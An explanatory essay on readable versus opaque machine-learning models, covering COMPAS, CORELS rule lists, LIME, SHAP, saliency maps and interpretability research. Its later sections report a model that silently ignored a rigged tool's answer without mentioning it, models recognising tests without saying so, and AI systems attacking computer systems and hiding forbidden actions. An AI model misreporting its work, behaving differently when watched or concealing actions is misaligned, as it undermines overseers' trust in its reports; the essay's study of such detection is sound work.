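Hospitals can get quicker warnings by tracking the ages of the women, the make of the scanner and the share of scans that the AI marks as high-risk, instead of waiting for outcomes. A change in any of these means the old evidence may no longer apply, though it does not prove that the system has got worse. A hospital that replaces its mammography machines can find this out before the first patient arrives, if the original testers recorded which machine they used.

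## The case for using a readable model instead

Testing an opaque model, recording the tests and repeating them whenever conditions change takes a lot of work. Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist who co-wrote the PULSE paper, thinks much of it is avoidable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that when a decision can badly harm someone, as in bail, parole or medical treatment, organisations should use a model that people can read. A readable model's calculation is itself the explanation, so the explanation is always accurate and nobody has to write a separate one.

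She limits the argument to high-stakes decisions and to models that people need to troubleshoot, so it doesn't rule out a model like PULSE. Her main example is COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. COMPAS is secret but probably not very complicated, which affects how much the example can prove.

### Rudin's reasons

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate than opaque ones, which is the usual argument for using opaque models. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables with columns for things like income or the number of past arrests. She says that when such data is well prepared, neural networks and random forests often do no better than rule lists or simple weighted sums. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. According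 to Rudin, readable models performed as well as the black boxes, and one won a prize.

Readability can even improve accuracy, because people who can see what a model is doing notice problems in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, including cable accounts dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team improved accuracy much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again, and its most accurate models were simple.

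Organisations that keep an opaque model often add an after-the-fact explanation. Rudin objects that such an explanation can't match the model perfectly, because if it did, the organisation could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are. An explanation can also predict the model's outputs well but give the wrong reasons for them. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data on reoffending, so an explanation might attribute a predicted arrest to the person being Black, even if the model never uses race.

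An opaque score is also hard to combine with facts it leaves out. COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current charge, and judges are supposed to add that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the model would see that the seriousness of the charge was missing and how much weight the other factors carried. Similarly, a loan officer who knows that an applicant is about to finish paying off her car can use line 2 of the three-line loan list to work out whether she will then qualify.

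### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Northpointe describes COMPAS as an assessment of adult offenders' risks and needs, to be used alongside professional judgement in decisions about placing them in the community. It draws on 137 variables from a questionnaire that covers money, housing and whether the person's mother was ever arrested, as well as past crimes. The results include a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending.

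Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wanted to know whether a readable model could do as well. Rudin was one of the team. They wrote a program called CORELS, which searches for the best short rule list, and ran it on the records of 6,907 people whom officials in Broward County, Florida, had scored with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. It produced this list:

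1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

In ten rounds of testing, each using a list of this kind built from nine tenths of the records and tried on the rest, the lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge. Results varied by nearly two percentage points between rounds, so this is a tie. Neither result is very impressive, because about 46% of the people in the data were charged again, and always predicting "no new charge" would have been right 54% of the time.

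Turning a ten-point score into a yes or no discards some information, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to COMPAS. A bigger limitation is that COMPAS is not a complex model. Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be readable if Northpointe published it. The tie therefore shows that courts gain no accuracy from a secret formula, but it is little evidence about complex ones. Angelino and colleagues provide more useful evidence on those. They also tried eight standard methods on the same records, including random forests and other opaque models but no neural networks, and found no statistically significant differences.

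Like COMPAS, the rule list wrongly predicts new charges for Black defendants more often than for white ones. The likely reason is easy to find because the list uses only age, sex and prior offences. The Black defendants in these records tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, against 2.6 for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues don't claim that the list is fair, but they argue that people can at least debate whether a court should count prior offences this way, because they can see that the list does.

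### Mistakes on the form

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) includes among the problems with secret scores the difficulty of making sure that staff calculated them from correct inputs. Rudin illustrates the problem by supposing that people filling in the COMPAS questionnaire get 1% of the answers wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that a form with 130 answers contains none is 0.99¹³⁰, or 27%. The other 73% of forms contain at least one. Shorter forms do much better:

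| Answers needed | Example | Forms with at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The rule list above | 3% |
| 9 | Public Safety Assessment, a published score | 9% |
| 26 | The COMPAS violence score alone | 23% |
| 130 | Most of the COMPAS questionnaire | 73% |

The 1% is an assumption, and the last row overstates the problem for any single score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) accept in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 variables. Many mistakes would also barely change a score built from dozens of answers, whereas one mistake can reverse the result of a short list of rules. For example, a 30-year-old with three prior offences gets the opposite prediction if a clerk enters four by mistake.

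Officials can miscalculate short, public scores too. Angelino and colleagues mention that this happened with the Public Safety Assessment in serious criminal cases and led to a lawsuit. The stronger argument for the rule list is that the defendant can catch the mistake. He can work out his prediction from his age and record in a few seconds and object if the official one is different. A defendant with a COMPAS score of 8 cannot tell which answers produced it.

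### The equation in the COMPAS guide

Northpointe's guide to COMPAS for practitioners gives an equation for the violence score as a weighted sum of the person's age, age at first arrest and three other quantities, but doesn't disclose the weights. Taken literally, the equation means each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found a way to check this for both the violence score and the general score. People with no criminal history, whose first arrest was the current one, should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the guide was right, plotting these lowest scores against age should give a straight line. The Florida data gave a bent one. On the general score, the lowest scores fell by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year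 after that. (These are changes in the raw score, before Northpointe converts it to the scale from 1 to 10.)

The test relied on only about 100 people, and the researchers didn't have their answers to many of the questions, so they had to assume that some of them had the lowest possible values on everything. But Northpointe didn't defend the equation in its reply, instead calling it "a clearly informal description" for practitioners and saying that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues answered that it was an equation and that other readers would take it as one.

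Misunderstanding how an opaque model works could have serious consequences. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, based on an analysis that assumed the effect of age was linear. Rudin and colleagues argue that this assumption is wrong and invalidates the analysis, and that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its links with age and criminal history. They can't prove this because only Northpointe has the formula.

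Defendants can't see all of COMPAS's variables and logic, although Northpointe says the agencies that use it can. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), the state's supreme court let judges use the score but required reports containing it to carry a written notice of its limitations, including that the company treats its weighting of the factors as a trade secret. The notice does nothing to make the model less opaque. This is the best evidence for Rudin's view that a document is a poor substitute for the model, although it applies most directly to secret models. If Northpointe published the formula, anyone could settle the question about age in a few minutes.

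### How CORELS searches

The rule list looks like something a probation officer might have jotted down, but it is the result of a large search. CORELS gives every possible list a penalty score and looks for the lowest:

penalty = share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule added to the model. For the Florida records it was 0.005, so an extra rule had to reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be worth including. With about 6,200 people in each training set, that means at least 31 fewer wrong predictions.

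The program started with about 122 candidate conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". There are about 1.8 million ways to choose three of them in order, and about 25 billion ways to choose five. CORELS avoids checking them all by using a method called branch and bound, which builds lists one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it calculates the lowest penalty that any completed version could have.

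Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5% of people. Its penalty is 0.335 + 3 × 0.005, or 0.350. CORELS then reaches an unfinished list whose two rules have already misclassified 34.5% of people. Later rules apply only to people the first two did not cover, so they can't correct those errors, and each adds another 0.005. Any list that begins with those two rules therefore has a penalty of at least 0.345 + 2 × 0.005, or 0.355. Because this is higher than 0.350, CORELS can discard all such lists, including nearly 1.7 million with five rules, without checking them. It saves more time by comparing unfinished lists that contain the same conditions in a different order and keeping only the better one.

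When no lists are left to check, the best remaining one is provably the best possible. Rudin reports that this took less than a minute for the Florida data. Older methods for building trees and lists add one condition at a time and rarely revise earlier choices, so they provide no measure of how far the result is from the best one. Rudin says these methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate, so people may have blamed readable models for the faults of the methods used to build them.

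The list is proven optimal only for the training data, the chosen λ and the candidate conditions. People chose the age bands, and with different bands the program would have found a different list. The second rule also changed in most of the ten test rounds, covering ages 21 to 22 instead of 21 to 23. Lowering λ to allow longer lists slows the search sharply. On a set of New York police stops with only 46 candidate conditions, lowering it from 0.04 to 0.0025 increased the running time from 0.6 seconds to about 27 minutes.

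### Why a simple model might exist at all

CORELS can find a good short list only if there is one. Rudin has a general argument that there often is, based on what researchers call the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model that is almost as good as the best one. If L(f) is the error of a model f, and f* is the best model, the set contains every f for which

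L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is however much extra error people are willing to accept.

Data are finite and usually noisy, so many quite different models usually fit them about equally well. If the set of well-fitting models is large and varied enough, Rudin argues, it probably includes some simple ones. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) makes this argument more precise and shows that, under certain assumptions, one can prove that a simpler accurate model exists before anyone has found it.

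Measuring the whole Rashomon set is usually impractical, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a rule of thumb, which is to run several very different methods on the same data, such as a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability). If they all perform about equally well, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for. The Florida records easily meet this condition.

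The argument gives a reason to look for a simple model but doesn't guarantee that an accurate one exists. It is most convincing where outcomes are hard to predict, as with reoffending, because noise keeps complex models from outperforming simple ones. If a complex model is right 99% of the time and simple methods are right 80% of the time, the same rule of thumb suggests that an equally accurate simple model is unlikely.

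Readable models also have a problem, because two of them can each be right about 66% of people and still disagree about as many as 68%, if they make their mistakes on different people. Whoever picks one of the models decides what happens to the people they disagree about, and the finished model contains no record of why it was picked.

### How much accuracy readable models give up

The evidence is mixed on whether readable models perform nearly as well as opaque ones. Across 90 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the best opaque model beat the best readable one on 62. The opaque models were neural networks, random forests, support vector machines and very large trees and rule sets. The readable models were trees, rule sets and weighted sums with at most seven leaves, rules or weights. The gap was small for most datasets and very large for a few, and the readable model did better on some.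 Seven is a strict limit, so slightly larger models that many people could still follow might have done better.

This supports Rudin's advice to try a readable model first, but not the stronger claim that a readable model will nearly always be as good. A lender can't tell from an average whether its own data are among the few cases where a readable model does much worse. The only way to find out is to build both kinds of model and compare them.

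*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is broader, covering 16 readable methods and 216 datasets, but it includes no opaque models, so it can't show how the two kinds compare in accuracy. One of the readable methods, which searches for the smallest accurate tree, took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary decision tree. Rudin responds to this kind of objection by arguing that computers' and analysts' time costs less than a flawed decision about bail.

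The best readable method overall in that study was the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It learns a curve for each input, showing how much each value adds to or subtracts from the score, and then adds up the results. Some versions also include pairs of inputs. Anyone can look up the effect of an income of 3,000 a month, but a model with 100 inputs has at least 100 curves. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* therefore classes EBMs as decomposable rather than simulatable, in Lipton's terms.

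Opaque models for tables have also improved since Rudin wrote. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table of past cases with known outcomes, it predicts the outcome of a new case without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared one such model, TabICLv2, with older methods on four collections of datasets. CatBoost, in the table below, is an opaque model that adds together the predictions of many decision trees.

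| Collection (number of datasets) | TabICLv2 (opaque) | CatBoost (opaque) | EBM (readable) | Logistic regression (readable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT (181) | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

EBMs score at most two points below CatBoost, the kind of opaque model Rudin had in mind, and slightly above it on one collection. They score between 1.4 and 5.1 points below TabICLv2, and the largest gap means 51 more wrong answers per thousand. Rudin's claim therefore held up well against the models of its time but holds up less well now. The comparison used at most 1,600 past cases from each dataset, so the gaps could differ for a bank with millions. Plain logistic regression does much worse than EBMs throughout, which suggests that some of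 the accuracy supposedly lost to readability is lost by choosing a weak readable method.

### A readable last step

Some researchers have tried to get the accuracy of the new models without the opacity by replacing only the last step of the neural network with something people can read.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, did this with a system called KernelICL. The underlying network, an earlier version of TabICL, turns each case into 512 numbers, placing cases it treats as similar close together. Normally another small network would turn those numbers into a prediction. KernelICL instead takes a weighted average of the known outcomes of past cases, giving more weight to closer ones. If the past borrowers who repaid their loans carry 80% of the weight, the new applicant's predicted chance of repaying is 80%.

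On 55 datasets, KernelICL was right 82.88% of the time, compared with 83.05% for the original network and 83.33% for a version that averages many runs of it. The loss of accuracy is tiny, but the explanations are often too long to use. In KernelICL's most accurate version, predictions were typically spread over the equivalent of 29% of the past cases, so a lender with 1,000 past loans would have to look at about 290 of them to understand one refusal. Restricting the system to the five closest cases makes the explanation short enough to read but lowers accuracy to 81.28%. When Eisenberg and colleagues tested their own stand-in for KernelICL, its most accurate setting trailed TabICLv2 by 0.5 to 4.6 points, so the loss of accuracy may be larger than the original figures suggest.

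Eisenberg and colleagues' own system, TICL³, fits a new weighted sum for every case. It starts with one set of weights for the whole dataset and adjusts them using the 400 past cases that the network ranks as most similar. Averaged over the four collections, it was 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2 but more accurate than EBMs. The inputs' contributions add up exactly to the score from which the system calculates its final probability. But Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that these contributions don't show how an input affected the choice of similar cases or the weights, so an input with a weight of zero can still change the answer.

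In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) attach short written rules to the features a neural network has learned. On a dataset of 1,000 credit applications, explaining one decision took 19 rules on average, each with about three conditions. The system did no better there than logistic regression, though it did much better on some of the other six datasets. The rules are also only rough labels. In a dataset about income, the label "female, aged 18 or under, working at most 24 hours a week" fits only 24% of the people for whom its feature is strongly active. Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, but acknowledge that they add the rules after training and can't find one for every feature.

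None of these systems is readable from start to finish. Suppose KernelICL bases a prediction about a loan applicant on the five past borrowers it rates most similar to her, four of whom failed to repay. She can check the arithmetic, and perhaps the five records, but she can't find out why the network rated them as similar to her. The reason might be her neighbourhood. The last step, which combines the borrowers' outcomes, is an improvement on an after-the-fact explanation because it is part of the calculation and can't misreport it. But the similarity rating, which most needs justifying, is still opaque. The quality of the old records also matters even more, since they are now the stated reason for the decision.

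### Images, speech and open-ended text

The case for readable models is weakest where individual inputs have no meaning on their own. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, and a rule about one of them would explain nothing. *Transparent AI* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to readable models, says the performance gap may be larger for data with very many inputs and for subtle patterns. Rudin agrees that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that short rules about pixels make no sense.

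Rudin replies that readability should mean something different for images. When experts explain how they identified a bird, they point to parts of it and say what those parts look like. Rudin's colleagues built a neural network that works similarly. During training, it picks out typical parts of the pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new picture, it looks for matching parts, scores how similar they are and adds up the scores for each species. Rudin says such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on, though harder to train.

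This has the same limitation as KernelICL. The similarity scores produce the answer, so the explanation is faithful, but a neural network determines what counts as similar. A birdwatcher who sees that two throats look alike can accept the match. If the throats look different, the birdwatcher can tell that something is wrong but not what.

Medical imaging offers evidence for both sides. In the Swedish mammography trial, screening with an opaque system found more cancers than screening without it. A hospital that waited for an equally good readable system could miss cancers in the meantime. But Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the state of the patient's lungs. She allows that some high-stakes tasks might need a complete black box, but says she has never come across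 such a task in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit.

Rudin has less to offer for speech and open-ended text. She sets the field three technical challenges, which are building logical rules, scoring systems and readable models for particular domains, and her worked example of the third uses images. A rule list chooses among a few fixed answers, but a system that answers any question in its own words has no fixed set to choose from. People who accept her argument can avoid using such systems for high-stakes decisions, or rely on tests and records instead.

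### What still has to be written down

A readable model needs no document describing how it calculates its answers, but it still needs most other documentation. The third rule in the CORELS list applies to people with "more than three prior offences", which could mean arrests, charges or convictions. When Rudin, Wang and Coker first tried to reconstruct COMPAS, they counted prior charges. Northpointe told them that COMPAS counts arrests, and the pattern became somewhat clearer when they switched. They also agree with a critic that convictions would be a better measure than either. A court using the CORELS list would need a written definition, because two courts with different definitions would in effect be using different models.

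A reader also needs to know what the list predicts. In these data it is a new charge within two years, which is not the same as a new crime. The records came from one county in 2013 and 2014, and Rudin and colleagues point out that the relation between age and crime has changed greatly in many parts of the United States. The reader needs the test results too, as well as the age bands and the value of λ, because different choices of bands or λ would have produced different rules.

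Angelino and colleagues add that the list is only for prediction and doesn't show what causes crime. It also treats wrongly detaining someone and wrongly releasing someone as equally bad, which a court may not want to do. Rudin and colleagues say outright that they are not recommending the list for use, but a judge couldn't learn that from its four lines.

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, governments could forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder proposal is to make organisations that introduce black boxes also document how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Since the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies so much between datasets, that figure would be more useful to a buyer than any general claim about trade-offs. However, the organisation would be testing a rival to its own product, and a company that charges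 for each prediction has little reason to find that a free set of three rules works just as well. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to keep organisations honest, but that would depend on outsiders having enough data to repeat the tests.

A readable model can also be the wrong one for the job. COMPAS includes separate scores for different decisions, and Rudin and colleagues report that Broward County used the parole score to decide whom to release before trial. Officials could make the same mistake with rule lists, since the rules would look just as clear for either decision. To prevent it, someone has to write down which decision each list is for.

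## The case for explaining opaque models and examining their internals

Some opaque models will stay in use, either because no readable model can do the task or because the opaque one makes fewer mistakes. Many researchers treat their opacity as a technical problem that better tools can reduce. If an applicant can find out which inputs led a model to reject her, or an auditor can find out what a network computes at its intermediate steps, they depend less on what the developers chose to document.

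How much explanation tools reduce the need for documentation depends on how well they work. Some explain one decision at a time, and several popular ones have proved easy to misread.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, dates from 2016 and needs only the ability to query a model. It fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour near a single case. For the applicant whom the loan network scored at 0.43, the software would take these steps:

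1. Make several thousand copies of her application and change some of the inputs in each copy at random.
2. Run every copy through the network and store the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight, so that the copies most like her real application count the most.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few inputs to the stored scores.
5. Present that sum as the explanation, for example that her debt payments lowered the score and her income raised it.

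In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that gives the smallest value of

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the network, z is one of the copies, π(z) is the copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs that g uses.

A version with one input and three cases shows what can go wrong. The network's scores in this table are invented, and the right-hand column gives the values of the straight line that fits them best.

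| Monthly debt payments | Weight | Network's score | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | ½ | 0.44 | 0.495 |
| 1,200 (the real application) | 1 | 0.43 | 0.375 |
| 1,300 | ½ | 0.20 | 0.255 |

The line falls by 0.12 for every extra 100 in debt payments. The applicant would reasonably conclude that paying off a debt of 100 a month would raise her score by 0.12, but her score would rise by only 0.01. The network's score hardly changes below 1,200 and drops steeply above it, and a straight line averages the two slopes. Using only copies very close to the real application can help, but somebody has to choose how close, and a different choice can produce a different explanation.

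The random changes also create applicants who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The network's scores for these applicants have no practical use, but they still affect the explanation. A dishonest lender could exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but scores applications fairly when they look made up. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that adversaries can manipulate explanation methods of this kind to disguise harmful decisions.

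### Shapley values

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, borrows from game theory. Suppose several players earn some money together and want to know how much each of them contributed. Lloyd Shapley's answer, from 1953, was to add the players one at a time, note how much the total changes when each one joins, and average over every order in which they could join. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the model's score as the money. With n inputs, the contribution of input i is

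φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The term v(S) is the model's score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's own values. Because a network cannot run with inputs missing, the software replaces the missing values with those of other applicants and averages the resulting scores.

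For a model with only two inputs, the calculation fits on a few lines. These scores are again invented:

| Inputs with the applicant's own values | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 |
| Income only | 0.58 |
| Debt payments only | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.43 |

There are two possible orders, so each counts for half. If income comes first, it moves the score from 0.60 to 0.58, a change of −0.02. If it comes after debt payments, it moves the score from 0.55 to 0.43, or −0.12. Income's average contribution is therefore −0.07. For debt payments, the two changes are −0.05 and −0.15, which average −0.10. The two contributions add up to −0.17, the difference between her score of 0.43 and the average score of 0.60.

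This exact match is the main attraction of Shapley values, and it partly addresses Rudin's objection that explanations lack fidelity. But most people would misread the numbers. Debt payments contribute −0.10, but replacing the applicant's debt payments with other people's would raise her score by 0.15 on average, from 0.43 to 0.58. Most of her low score comes from the combination of her income and her debts, and the formula splits that effect equally between them.

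The result also depends on who the other applicants are. If the software compared her only with people the lender had approved, and their average score was 0.80, the contributions would have to add up to −0.37, even though neither the model nor her application had changed. And with 100 inputs there are far too many sets to check, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample. (Decision trees are an exception, because a faster exact method exists for them.)

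LIME and SHAP partly explain individual decisions, which documentation rarely does. But a reader can't interpret a LIME explanation without knowing which cases counted as nearby, or a SHAP explanation without knowing the comparison group, so somebody has to record those choices.

### Saliency maps

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to the network's answer. The simplest version uses gradients, which measure how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Plain gradient maps are often noisy, so researchers have proposed many refinements. One multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, and GradCAM uses a late layer to highlight coarser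 regions.

People often judged saliency maps by whether the highlighted areas looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that do not rely on appearance.

In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down until they had erased everything it had learned. A map that stays the same throughout cannot depend on what the network learned. In their second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of them right. It could do this only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They point out that if an explanation of a CT scan stays the same after someone assigns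 the diagnoses at random, it never explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. Their maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without access to the network or its training data. A developer using one of these maps to look for faults in a network would have seen the same picture whether the network worked or not.

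Integrated gradients and the method that multiplies gradients by pixel values had mixed results. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were scrambled almost immediately. The outline persisted because of the multiplication. In pictures of handwritten digits, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is, and the digit stands out even if the network's weights are random. Someone checking the map by eye would be convinced by the part that does not come from the network.

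Later studies complicated these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including one based on SHAP, did respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) identified a more basic problem, that the results of the randomisation test depend on the images. The researchers made pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to label them by only one, so they knew which object a good map should highlight. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed the modified test.

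This makes failing the 2018 test on one set of images weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. It doesn't show that guided backpropagation works in general, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like outside such artificial pictures. Passing the test doesn't prove much either, since a map can change when the weights change and still highlight the wrong things. Researchers still use the test as a minimum standard. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, ran it on a new image classifier and reported that the maps changed a great deal, as they should.

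### Features and circuits inside a network

None of these methods describes what happens between the input and the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe this by finding meaningful parts inside a trained network and working out how they interact.

The raw material is activations, the numbers that the network's units produce while it processes a particular input. Single units are usually a poor place to look. Like unit 37 in the loan network, most do not correspond to any one idea, and the same unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many units that correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a number ending in 91. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of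 them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations, each d is a pattern from the dictionary, and nearly all the a's are zero. People or other models then name each pattern by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

A circuit is a group of features that affect one another and together produce some behaviour. Researchers can draw part of one as an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's checks on its language model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Researchers asked the model to use a calculating tool on a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The graph contained an "ends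 in 91" feature, which had become active while the model was reading the question, and an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The "ends in 91" feature had the stronger effect. The model had apparently worked out the answer before it used the tool, and then reported that answer instead of the tool's.

A model card could report how often a model ignores its tools, but explaining why would require an examination like this one. However, the method is slow, the dictionaries have unpredictable gaps, and the patterns can be hard to name.

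### Putting activations into words

Asking a language model why it gave an answer is much easier, but Casper and colleagues note that the justifications models offer tend not to match their actual reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to get text out of the activations instead. Their system uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of activations and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards the pair for making the difference small:

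‖h − R(z)‖²

where z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt list. A description that leaves out something important should make the numbers harder to rebuild. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and some aren't. When the researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, the descriptions indicated that it was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". But one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. To test the claim about the rhyme, the researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", turned the edited text back into activations and fed the difference into the model. The new rhyme fitted the edit about half the time. The researchers advise trusting general themes,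 especially ones that recur from word to word, over specific details. That is sensible, but they could measure the error rate only for claims about the prompt, because those can be checked against the text. Claims about the model's internal reasoning may be more or less reliable.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, the tool's descriptions contained signs that the model recognised it was being tested. The same was true of less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, though the model never mentioned any suspicion in its written output. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, so a record of good behaviour would be weaker evidence about real use. The percentages are only useful for comparing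 settings, because the researchers marked a whole transcript as "aware" if any of 50 randomly chosen points in it showed signs of awareness, and sampling more points would have given higher figures.

### Less ambitious goals

Lindsey (December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause. One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such incidents need to know what the model was "thinking" and what drove its decisions.

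Another reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

Both teams still examine internals, and Lindsey argues that the need for it has grown. But making large networks readable is no longer the main goal of the people best placed to do it. For now, examining internals can answer some specific questions about a large model, and anyone relying on the model will need other evidence for the rest.

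### What different kinds of access allow

Outsiders can't use most of these tools unless the developer lets them. LIME needs only queries, but gradients and activations come from inside the network. Casper and colleagues divide the access an auditor might have into four kinds:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs the auditor chooses | Running tests, looking for failures by trial and error |
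| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs | A better-guided search for failures |
| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain the model | Systematic searches for failures, study of features, retraining to uncover hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Tracing problems to their source, choosing tests the developer skipped |

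Gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in its input, are easier to compute with white-box access. An auditor with only black-box access to an image classifier could estimate them by slightly changing each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph, one at a time, which takes 150,529 queries, including one for the original. With white-box access, a single backward pass through the network gives the same information more precisely. Casper and colleagues say that many black-box methods of searching for failures are just inefficient versions of white-box ones.

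They also argue that examining a model's internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent, which queries cannot do without further assumptions. For example, a language model might flatter its users' political views. An auditor with black-box access can collect conversations in which it doesn't, while one with white-box access can try to train a classifier to tell from the activations whether the user is liberal or conservative. If no classifier can, the model probably lacks the information it would need to adjust its answers. This is a good argument, but such a result may be rare. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the activations of Anthropic's models contain traits such as the user's gender and occupation when the conversation reveals them. If a classifier succeeds, the auditor learns only that the model could flatter the user and still doesn't know whether it does.

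Retraining has a clearer use in testing for dangerous knowledge. Developers often train a model not to reveal such knowledge, but it may still be there, and a small amount of further training can bring it back. An auditor who can retrain the model can find this out before someone else does.

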